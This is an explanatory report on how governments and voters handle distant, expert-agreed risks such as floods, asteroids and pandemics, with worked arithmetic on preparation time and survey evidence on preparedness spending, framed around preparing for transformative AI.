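# How societies respond to agreed but distant risks, and how much time that leaves to prepare for transformative AI

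## What an agreed but distant risk is, and how preparation time is measured

An agreed but distant risk is a danger that most relevant experts accept as real and serious years before it arrives. Climate change is the best-known example. Others are the thinning of the ozone layer, the next influenza pandemic, and pension shortfalls in ageing countries. Governments acted on some of these risks in time, and on others late or only in part, and social scientists have spent decades trying to explain the difference. The question has become more pressing since many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers began to warn of dangers from systems that do not yet exist.

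A society can have decades of warning about a danger and spend only the last few years preparing for it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1998 the British government decided to ban white asbestos, the most common kind. The introduction to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) opens with these two dates. Asbestos is an imperfect example of a distant risk, because workers were already falling ill in 1898 and Britain introduced weaker controls before the ban. But a society can lose time in the same way over a danger that lies wholly in the future.

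### What the experts agree on

Experts who agree that a danger is real may still disagree about when it will come, how large it will be or what would stop it. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, warned that quantum computers, which exploit the physics of very small particles, could break the encryption that protects bank payments and much else online. By 2015, Mosca wrote, it was no longer in question that such machines would come, but nobody could say when. A remedy was already in sight, though, in new forms of encryption that withstand every known quantum attack.

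An asteroid can present nearly the reverse. In *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5* (2024), a rehearsal by discussion, NASA and the US disaster agency FEMA gave some 95 participants an invented asteroid that might hit Earth in about 14 years. The date was firm, but the asteroid's size and the damage it could do were highly uncertain. Engineers have tried only one way of deflecting an asteroid in space, ramming it with a spacecraft, and they have done so once.

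Many participants wanted a closer look at the asteroid as soon as possible. But because its size was uncertain, they did not expect anyone to pay for that look until the risk was clearer, even though its purpose was to clarify the risk. "Congress will tell us to wait," one commented anonymously, Courthouse News reported. This was a guess made during a two-day rehearsal that did not test how Congress would respond, but many of the people guessing work for agencies that depend on its budgets.

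### Three time patterns, and a case that may fit none

Specialists can be sure that another pandemic will come but have no idea whether it will be next winter or in thirty years. Climate change has no single day of arrival, and each year of emissions adds to the harm. It is the leading case in Hale's *Long problems*, which uses the title phrase for problems whose causes and effects both unfold over long periods. Other dangers have a known deadline. Programmers who had stored years as two digits knew to the second when their software would start to mistake 2000 for 1900.

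These patterns overlap. A new virus can appear almost overnight, yet *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) treats COVID-19 as a "creeping crisis", a kind of threat whose power to disrupt society is not fully understood.

Transformative AI has an uncertain arrival date, as a pandemic does, but its chance of arriving does not stay roughly level from year to year, because it depends on how far developers have got. Their progress accumulates, like carbon dioxide in the air, but the harm may not, since a system might do little damage until it passes some threshold of ability and a great deal afterwards. There is also no fixed deadline. Transformative AI may therefore fit none of the patterns. It is also unusual among risks because companies are trying hard to make it arrive.

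The term itself needs care. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The definition goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who was writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and who named the agricultural revolution as a second yardstick. Because that left so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version. AI would count if it met any one of these descriptions:

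- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of this size.
- It could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as a technology of surveillance or as autonomous weapons.

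Neither version strictly implies the other, as Karnofsky acknowledged. Both define transformative AI by its effects on the world, whether or not it resembles a human mind. The term is therefore broader than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can) or "superintelligence" (an intellect far beyond people's in virtually every field), because a system could greatly speed up science and still be poor at much else.

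Readers tended to take "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than was meant. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to far more modest changes. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, repeats the 2016 definition word for word. That definition doesn't specify whether the transition would be good or bad. Someone can expect transformative AI within ten years and think it safe, so people can agree that it is coming without agreeing that it is a risk.

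### The arithmetic of preparation

Warning time runs from the first credible expert warning to the arrival of the danger. Military planners have long used a version of it. The Australian Government's *Defence Strategic Review* (2023) defines "strategic warning time" as a country's estimate of how long an adversary would need to launch a major attack once its intent is established. After the Second World War, Australian planners assumed they would have ten years. They gave up that assumption in 2020. An invasion was still a remote possibility, but more countries could now strike over long distances. Warning time is therefore an estimate that can shrink while a country is relying on it.

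Its starting point is also a matter of judgement. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning about CFCs, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, to 1974, but acknowledges that some people would point to earlier clues.

Two more quantities complete the calculation. Response lag is the time from the first credible warning to the first binding rule or large commitment of money. Build time is what a protective measure needs, after the decision, before it works. Then:

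usable preparation time = warning time − response lag

shortfall = build time − usable preparation time

Usable preparation time is the time a society spends preparing. The shortfall is the number of years by which protection comes too late, and it is negative when protection comes early.

Mosca proposed a similar rule for quantum computers. If the machines are ten years away and an organisation needs eleven years to replace its encryption, it is already too late. The rule also counts how long data must stay confidential, since an eavesdropper can store today's messages and read them when the machines exist. Let x be the years for which data must stay confidential, y the years of replacement work and z the years until the machines arrive; the organisation is safe only if x + y < z. Mosca counts from the present, so his formula leaves out the years an organisation has already wasted, which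 the response lag includes.

Suppose engineers forecast that a town will flood in 20 years. The town debates for 8 years, then funds a barrier that takes 15 years to build. Its usable preparation time is 20 − 8 = 12 years and its shortfall is 15 − 12 = 3 years, so the flood arrives before the barrier is finished. Fifteen years is realistic. The Dutch took sixteen years to build the Eastern Scheldt storm surge barrier, according to Utrecht University's *Adapting to climate change will take time*, and about thirty to design and build the Delta Works, the system of sea defences that includes it.

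| Case (all figures in years) | Warning time | Response lag | Build time | Usable preparation time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town as described | 20 | 8 | 15 | 12 | 3 late |
| The flood comes 5 years sooner | 15 | 8 | 15 | 7 | 8 late |
| The town debates for 5 years less | 20 | 3 | 15 | 17 | 2 to spare |
| The builders need 5 years less | 20 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 2 to spare |
| The town waits until the flood is certain | 20 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 10 late |
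| No debate, but a slower barrier | 20 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 5 late |

A year gained on any of the three inputs helps equally, so cutting five years from the debate helps exactly as much as cutting five years from construction. The inputs differ in how far anyone can change them. The town cannot postpone its flood (a society might be able to postpone a technology), and engineering sets a minimum build time. Only politics limits how short or long the debate can be, which is why the response lag so often decides the outcome. The last row is the exception because its build time exceeds the whole warning time. The town cannot finish a barrier before the flood, however quickly it decides, so it needs something faster to build, such as higher river walls.

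An uncertain date makes this harder, because planning for the average or most likely date hides the risk of finishing too late. Suppose that the flood may come in year 15, year 20 or year 30, with equal chances. A barrier that opens in year 23 saves the town in only one case out of three, even though it opens little more than a year after the average flood date. If the town debates for 5 years instead of 8, the barrier opens in year 20 and saves it in two cases, though only just in one of them. To be safe in all three, the town must start building at once.

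When a danger can strike in any year, there is no warning time from which to subtract the response lag and build time. The relevant measure is their sum, which is the number of years the town spends unprotected. At an invented risk of 3 per cent a year, a town unprotected for 23 years has about a one in two chance (1 − 0.97²³) of being flooded before it is protected. When a danger accumulates, every year of lag adds some harm, but there is no year after which preparing becomes pointless.

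The shortest lag is not necessarily the best one. Winter and Bullock argue that rules for a technology nobody yet understands often misfire. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Hale calls the wider problem "institutional lag", which is different from response lag. It means that a response stays in place after the problem has changed, as *Long Problems*, the Stanford Social Innovation Review's review of his book, explains. But Winter and Bullock also see reasons not to wait. They write that recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years, and that a government that begins only when the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to respond in proportion. The two claims are compatible. The town may well take some years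 off the construction if it spends its 8 years surveying the riverbed and training engineers, but it gains nothing by spending them repeating the first year's arguments.

### Four levels of response

The length of the response lag depends on what counts as a response. The weakest kind is a statement, such as a speech, a declaration or an open letter. A procedure, such as a committee, an inquiry or a negotiation, is stronger. Next comes a binding rule or a budget, which obliges somebody to act or pays them to. The response lag ends only at this stage. The strongest kind is working protection, such as a barrier that actually closes.

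London's flood barrier illustrates all of this. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 300 people in Britain, and the committee that reviewed it recommended that the government investigate a barrier. According to the Environment & Society Portal, serious progress began only after floods in Hamburg in 1962 prompted a second review, by the scientist Hermann Bondi in 1967. Parliament passed the Thames Barrier Act in 1972. Construction started in 1974 and ended by 1982, and the barrier was first used in 1983, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Thames Barrier*. London avoided a great flood in those three decades by luck. If 1953 is the first warning, the response lag was 19 years and the build time about 10. Counting the first committee as the response would have put the lag at close to zero.

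Even a law may not produce protection. The United States Congress told NASA to survey hazardous asteroids more than 140 metres across by 2020. The survey was still incomplete in 2021, a delay that the American Foreign Policy Council's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission* criticized. In 2024 NASA gave June 2028 as the proposed launch date for the space telescope that should speed up the search.

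People who count statements will therefore overestimate preparation. Suppose the mayor of the invented town signs a declaration in year 1 calling the flood a grave threat. An observer who treats this as the response will calculate a lag of 1 year, 19 years of usable preparation time and a barrier finished with 4 years to spare, when the barrier is actually 3 years late. The mayor gave up nothing by signing, and the declaration did not bring forward any contracts. Ten more like it would leave the barrier just as late, even though a chart of declarations per year would look encouraging.

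Procedures are harder to judge, because a commission may do surveys that shorten construction later, or it may exist to delay the vote. Having no procedure is also a problem. The NASA exercise revealed no clear process, in the United States or internationally, for deciding which space missions to send. It also raised the problem of sustaining the effort for 14 years, through budget cycles, changes of political leadership and fatigue with the warning. Similarly, a town that approves the money in year 8 has to keep approving it until year 23.

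## Why voters and governments put off prevention

The invented town spent 8 of its 20 years of warning on debate. Real governments lose years in much the same way, and political scientists have often blamed voters. If voters reward politicians for sending money after a flood but not for asking them to pay for a barrier beforehand, politicians who want to stay in office have a reason to put off building it.

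### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). Healy and Malhotra compared American disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. Federal accounts record the place and programme for each item of spending, so they could separate relief, which is help given after harm has happened, from preparedness, which is spending in advance to prevent a danger or reduce its harm. For example, they counted payments to farmers for lost crops as relief and flood control projects as preparedness. They took figures for the damage natural disasters had done in each county from another database.

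They then estimated how the vote for the president's party moved with damage and spending over the three years before each election. In simplified form:

vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, and the year effect removes national swings, such as those caused by a recession. This leaves a comparison of each county with its own past, which shows whether the president's party did better than usual in counties that had received more relief than usual.

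Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person won the party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, and the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 this had fallen to 5 cents, or 1 cent excluding grants to fire services that mostly concerned terrorism. These figures don't prove that voters caused the imbalance, but officials at FEMA, the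 disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that relief had grown partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help the victims.

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic in a narrower sense than having a short memory. Voters gave about as much credit for relief in earlier years as for relief in the election year. Confusion over who deserved the credit did not seem to explain why voters failed to reward preparedness, because they ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Direct relief payments to individuals won votes, while relief that went to local governments, for work such as clearing debris, won none. Voters may therefore have been rewarding the payments rather than relief as such. The data could not show whether they would also have rewarded preparedness money paid directly to them, because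 only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

### How a dollar of preparedness came to be worth fifteen

Voters would be right to ignore preparedness if it did little good, so Healy and Malhotra estimated how much damage it prevented. They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1 per cent more was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage in the following cycle.

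Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1 per cent increase is $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so the resulting 0.105 per cent reduction saves $49.4 million. Each extra dollar therefore saves $7.37 in damage within a single election cycle.

A levee goes on working after that, although it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4 per cent a year and wear of 6 per cent a year, which compound to 17 and 26 per cent over four years. Each cycle's saving is then worth 1/(1.17 × 1.26) of the one before, or about 68 per cent. The whole series adds up to

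7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1),

which is a little over $15.

The figure is much less exact than it looks, because the statistical uncertainty in the 0.105 alone could put the total anywhere from roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down would probably have saved less. Still, other estimates are of the same order. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites one of $13 from the US Chamber of Commerce. Prevention would be a good investment even if it saved only $3 per dollar, but voters gave presidents no credit for spending on it.

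### What voters say they want

Election results record what voters did, and Healy and Malhotra inferred from them what voters wanted. Later researchers asked directly.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans each to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent put 48 per cent into preparedness. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, preparedness received about 3 per cent of what the federal government spent on the two between 1985 and 2010. They still treated the 48 per cent as a sign of public reluctance, because it is slightly less than half. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, read it as strong support. Their reading is more natural, though someone with no opinion might also divide the money roughly in half.

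Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster were no more willing than others to invest in preparing for the next one. This was true whether experience was measured by respondents' own reports or by records of injuries and damage in their counties. Patient people, however, were more willing to invest. A possible reason experience made no difference is that people who live through a flood learn that floods happen, but not how much a levee would have saved.

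To test this, Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen third of their respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These people gave preparedness an average of about $5 million more, or a twentieth of the budget, than the group that received no information, which gave $44 million. Another third read about the kinds of relief a government can offer, and their answers hardly changed, which suggests that people already had relief in mind. In a second experiment, respondents considered a dam that would save $20 million in flood damage. Cutting its price from $14 million to $2 million raised support from about 63 to 68 on a 100-point scale. Information matters, then, but neither effect is large.

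Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) told people how much their state spent on disaster preparedness and relief, along with the national average and the state's past losses. According to Gilens and colleagues, respondents on average wanted about six times as much of both. They wanted more spent on preparedness, then, but in the same proportion to relief as before. State legislators believed that their constituents cared more about relief, and gave more weight to support for relief when they had to choose. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on the study, tells legislators that they are passing up votes.

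Gilens and colleagues ran the most thorough survey, of 2,932 American adults in 2021, and repeated part of it with 2,104 in 2023. They use "prevention" for everything that this report calls preparedness. They found that 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention first, while 20 per cent chose relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

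People can say they favour prevention without giving anything up, so the survey included several checks on their answers. Before reading about either idea, respondents wrote down whatever came to mind about spending on disasters. Prevention came up in 30 per cent of the answers and relief in 33 per cent. Respondents also read a series of arguments for relief and another for prevention, in random order, and prevention kept nearly all of its lead afterwards.

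In the most relevant test, each respondent rated four imaginary governors running for re-election. The governors differed in whether they had increased spending on prevention or on relief, and any increase came with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much support as raising it on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

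By 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's minds, respondents still put prevention first. But support for spending more on prevention had dropped by 6.6 points, compared with 3.0 points for relief.

### Squaring the surveys with the elections

Prevention won three times as much support as relief in the survey but none in real elections. Both results can be right if voters would reward preparedness but rarely hear about it. Every survey respondent learned what the governor had done. Nobody gives voters that information in an ordinary election year, and there was often little to report. In the three years before the 2004 election, the federal government spent $68.18 a person on relief and 53 cents a person on preparing for natural disasters, an amount only an unusually attentive voter would notice.

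Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and it is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters reward larger preparedness projects, which ought to be easier to notice, and found no evidence that they do. But they had no measure of news coverage, so they could not check whether voters reward the projects they hear about.

Project Impact, a FEMA programme, comes closest to a test of whether voters reward prevention they know about. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and worked on preparedness with local businesses and community leaders, so residents had some chance of hearing about it. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 per cent more favourable to them in these counties than elsewhere. FEMA chose the communities, so something else about them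 may explain the difference. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day as an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the programme had reportedly helped to limit.

State ballot measures let voters decide on preparedness directly. Gilens and colleagues found 12 measures on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. State legislatures referred 11 of these to voters at general elections, and 9 of the 11 passed. That is 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of all measures referred in the same way, though one more defeat would have put the rate below average. Voters therefore don't seem especially opposed to preparedness, but 11 votes are too few to show much more than that.

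The two studies draw opposite conclusions from one of the measures, California's Proposition 1E, which raised $4.1 billion for flood defences in 2006. It won 64.3 per cent of the vote, and a poll two weeks earlier had put support at 59.6 per cent among people with an opinion. To Gilens and colleagues, this suggests that people vote as they tell pollsters they will. Healy and Malhotra stress that the measure followed Hurricane Katrina. Experts had called the levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but the state took large-scale action only after Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the official argument for the measure cited the hurricane. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that puts a known problem on the agenda.

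Californians were willing to pay for levees, but it took a disaster in another state to get the question onto their ballot. That kind of attention soon fades. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

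Most voters favour preparedness when somebody describes it to them, but otherwise they seldom judge politicians by it. Officials who expect no reward for it at the next election may therefore be right, even though they misread voters' opinions. Short, who co-wrote the survey, overstated the evidence when telling Georgia Tech that officials who expect voters to ignore or punish spending on prevention "are wrong".

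### A measure that pays for the town and not for the mayor

An officeholder has reasons to delay prevention even when voters favor it. Suppose the invented town can strengthen its river walls for $10 million a year over one four-year term. The stronger walls will prevent an average of $6 million of flood damage a year from year 5 to year 24.

| Term of office | Cost ($ million) | Damage prevented ($ million) | Who is in office |
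|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–4 | 40 | 0 | The mayor |
| Years 5–8 | 0 | 24 | The mayor, if re-elected |
| Years 9–24 | 0 | 96 | The mayor's successors |

The town should build the walls, because it would spend $40 million and save $120 million. If it discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, it would spend $37 million to save $79 million, still a return of more than two to one.

The mayor, though, must defend four years of higher taxes at the first election, before the walls have prevented any damage. Suppose the mayor has a 60 per cent chance of winning anyway. In the second term the walls prevent $24 million of damage, but a flood that never came is hard to notice, so suppose voters credit the mayor with a quarter of that amount. The expected credit is 0.6 × 0.25 × 24, or $3.6 million, against $40 million of blame for the higher taxes.

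Even if publicity made voters notice every dollar that the walls saved, the mayor's expected credit would rise only to $14.4 million, well short of $40 million. Borrowing would help more. A loan at 3 per cent, repaid evenly over 24 years, would cost the town about $2.2 million a year, and the mayor could expect blame for about $14 million of the repayments. The mayor's expected credit would then roughly equal the blame if voters noticed the whole benefit, but would still fall short if they noticed only a quarter of it.

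This makes the ballot measures less encouraging. Proposition 1E paid for its levees with bonds, and successful measures in Oregon and Pennsylvania also used bonds. Voters agreed to fund preparedness with most of the payment postponed, which is easier than agreeing to pay at once.

Who pays for prevention also matters. Suppose the town raises its $10 million a year from 100 firms along the river. Each pays $100,000 a year and has a strong reason to hire a lobbyist. If 100,000 households share the savings, each is better off by an average of $60 a year, and few will come to a council meeting over that amount. Gilens and colleagues suspect that a similar imbalance favours relief over prevention, because the victims of a particular flood are a small group with an urgent and obvious claim, while the people a levee would protect are a large group with a vague one.

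Finally, the walls may also protect other towns along the river. If two-thirds of the protection goes to towns downstream, the walls are worth about $26 million to the town that pays $37 million for them. The region would still gain from the walls, but this time the mayor can refuse them without failing the town. Each town would also prefer its neighbour to build them. Countries face the same difficulty over climate change, where most of the benefit of any one country's emission cuts goes to other countries.

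### Rational voters who punish prevention

The mayor's voters were inattentive, but Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational and the outcome is just as bad. Voters in the model do not know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect these incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

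A much simpler example, with invented numbers, illustrates this. Suppose that two in every ten mayors are corrupt and always want an expensive flood barrier, because they can steer the contracts to their friends. The other eight are honest and want a barrier only when the river is dangerous, which is half the time. Voters can't tell for themselves whether the river is dangerous.

Of ten mayors, then, the two crooked ones and four of the honest ones will propose a barrier. A mayor who proposes one therefore has a two in six chance of being crooked, compared with two in ten for a replacement drawn at random, so voters do better to throw the mayor out. Every mayor who wants to stay in office, honest or not, learns not to propose a barrier. The voters know that the town is underprotected, but they have no reason to dismiss a mayor for it, because a new one would face the same incentives. Relief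 causes less suspicion because everyone can see the damage it is meant to repair.

*Who Do You Trust?* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023) used a laboratory game to test whether distrust of leaders can reduce spending on prevention. Players could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster, but only their leader knew how much prevention cost, and the leader could exaggerate the amount. When the rules let leaders profit from excess contributions, players trusted them less and contributed less, apparently because they recognized the leader's incentive to exaggerate.

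The respondents in the survey by Gilens and colleagues seemed less worried about corruption. They considered the risk of it a fairly weak reason for putting relief first, and they readily rewarded governors who spent on prevention. Gilens and colleagues compare prevention with military spending, which the public supports even though it is also hard to monitor and prone to corruption. However, the governors in the survey were hypothetical and had no contractors for respondents to distrust. Distrust probably explains some of the underspending on particular projects, but it explains less convincingly why preparedness as a whole gets so little money.

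Inattention and suspicion call for different remedies. If voters are only inattentive, a mayor should advertise the flood walls. If they are suspicious, advertising could make things worse, and the town would do better to have independent engineers publish their assessment of the flood risk before the mayor proposes anything.

### When governments do invest early

Some governments accept costs now for benefits that arrive long after they have left office. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs used the history of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to explain when they do this. He argued that a government must meet three conditions.

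To invest in prevention, a government needs to be able to impose visible burdens on voters without much fear of losing office. A mayor with a 60 per cent chance of re-election doesn't have that security. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, by Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, found that members of the US Congress whose districts had been through a hurricane became more likely to support bills for stronger environmental regulation, and that they lost votes at the following elections. Most of the change came from members in safe seats, who could lose votes without much risk of losing their seats.

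A government that is secure in office may still do nothing about a distant risk. To invest in prevention, its leaders must also believe that the investment will bring society large long-term benefits. Distant benefits are hard to forecast, so a government may hold back from a good investment simply because nobody can show convincingly that it will be worthwhile. Participants in NASA's asteroid rehearsal expected this kind of hesitation, predicting that no one would fund a mission until the risk was clearer.

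Jacobs's last condition is institutional capacity, the ability to adopt the measure despite opposition from organised groups. These groups would usually rather shift the cost to others than pay a share of it for a benefit decades away. The 100 riverside firms, for instance, will argue for a tax on households before they argue for a better wall. A government with a secure majority can overrule such groups more easily than one that needs the agreement of several chambers, courts and regional authorities.

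Because each condition is necessary, the chance of meeting all of them can be low even when each looks likely on its own. If three conditions were independent and each held 60 per cent of the time, all three would hold only 22 per cent of the time, though real conditions are unlikely to be independent. This would help to explain why early action is uncommon even if no one is foolish or wicked. It also suggests that expert warnings have most effect when a government doubts that the return is real, because experts can do much less about its majority or its opponents.

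### The case that counts only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the cost-benefit analysis the US government already uses for road safety and pollution would justify far more spending to prevent catastrophes, even if future generations counted for nothing. They therefore dispute the idea that governments neglect catastrophes because so many of the people who stand to lose are not yet born.

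They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's published guesses for the next 100 years, which are 10 per cent for a disaster caused by AI, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. At least five in every nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

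Next they list measures that the United States could take, among them better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over a decade and assume that the whole package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

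- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk lowers each American's chance of death by 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at between about $7 million and $16.5 million. At $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years, the highest rate that official guidance prescribes, reduces this to $646 billion.
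- About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is $517 billion.

The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test that counts only the interests of living Americans. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for most of these inputs. With the figures they consider more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

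The weak point is the estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which is a judgement that no experiment could confirm. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a very large number of worlds that seem just like ours, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This clarifies the claim but doesn't add much evidence for it.

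The argument depends far more on the size of the risk than on any view about future people. Counting only living Americans, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, or about 4 per cent of the total risk assumed for the decade. That seems achievable. But if the total risk is ten times smaller, as a sceptic might think, the package would have to remove about 40 per cent of it to break even, which is much harder to believe.

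A second version of the argument, for pandemics, avoids most of this difficulty because it does not assume an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Pandemics that damaging have occurred about once a century, so the risk in any year is about 1 per cent. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

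Shulman and Thornley also note that a single country has reason to spend too little. On their cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, because Americans would receive only $646 billion of the benefit. Countries that shared the cost could each gain more than they paid.

Voters may well accept a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, because it asks them to pay little more than the protection is worth to them. Politicians may still not propose one, since American presidents won no votes for preparedness spending that returned perhaps $15 for every dollar.

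### Bodies that speak for the future

Some countries have created offices to represent people who can't yet vote. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The Finnish committee examines long-term questions and responds to government reports on them. The Welsh commissioner advises public bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations that those bodies must either follow or give reasons for rejecting. Neither can veto a law or a budget, so both are procedures on the scale of responses set out earlier. Their effect is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what Finland or Wales would have done without them.

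If Shulman and Thornley are right, governments neglect living people as well as future generations, because most of the years of life that Americans would gain from preventing a catastrophe in the next decade would go to people already alive. Present voters lack information more than representation. A body that regularly published independent estimates of a danger and the cost of preventing it could help inform them. It would give voters a reason to notice a levee and some assurance, from someone other than the mayor, that the levee was needed.

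Such a body would still depend on the politicians whose habits it was meant to correct. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the right to comment on bills. When the first commissioner's five-year term ended, parliament did not appoint another.

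## Pandemics: preparedness that grows after an outbreak and then shrinks

Israel's parliament let a small office lapse, and governments have repeatedly done the same with their pandemic defences, which cost far more and need constant upkeep. A levee can stand for decades with modest repairs, but masks expire, trained staff find other jobs and laboratories close when their grants run out. Since a pandemic can begin in any year, a country has to keep funding these defences to stay protected.

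### Seventeen years of warnings

SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003, infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. Health workers stopped it by isolating patients, which worked because people with SARS were most infectious once they were plainly ill. Governments then moved quickly by diplomatic standards. In May 2005 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted revised International Health Regulations, a treaty that obliges every country to be able to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. Countries had until June 2012 to build the laboratories and surveillance systems this required. Only about a fifth told the WHO they had met the deadline.

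Some governments that had suffered an outbreak went further. Taiwan, which SARS hit hard, set up a command centre for epidemics in 2004. South Korea ran short of tests during a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related virus, and changed its law so that regulators could approve privately made tests in an emergency. They approved the first one for COVID-19 on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than twenty confirmed cases. Bechtel and Mannino found that living through a disaster does not make individuals more eager to prepare for the next one. A health ministry can do better than its citizens because it can write the lesson into law, which doesn't depend on anyone remembering it.

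The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016. The WHO declared an international emergency only in August 2014, about five months after Guinea reported the outbreak, and several expert panels criticised the delay. Governments responded by giving the WHO an emergencies programme and a contingency fund. In 2017 a group of governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines against diseases that drug companies find unprofitable.

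By then, global health leaders were saying openly that the world was unprepared. At a 2017 event on whether the world was ready for the next pandemic, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's new director-general, said it was not, as he recalled in a WHO speech in September 2026. Since 2018 the WHO has used the name "Disease X" for a pandemic pathogen that nobody has yet identified, according to Fortune's *Pandemic treaty mission critical for humanity* (2024).

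The most precise warning came in September 2019, about three months before COVID-19 appeared. In *A World at Risk*, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), an independent panel that the WHO and the World Bank had set up in 2018, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus like the influenza of 1918 could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. The Board blamed a "cycle of panic and neglect" for poor preparedness.

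Nearly 17 years passed between the WHO's global alert about SARS in March 2003 and the first COVID-19 cases. The first binding rule came a little over 2 years after the alert, which left more than 14 years of usable preparation time. That was longer than most of the invented towns had, yet almost every country was unprepared.

### The wrong pandemic

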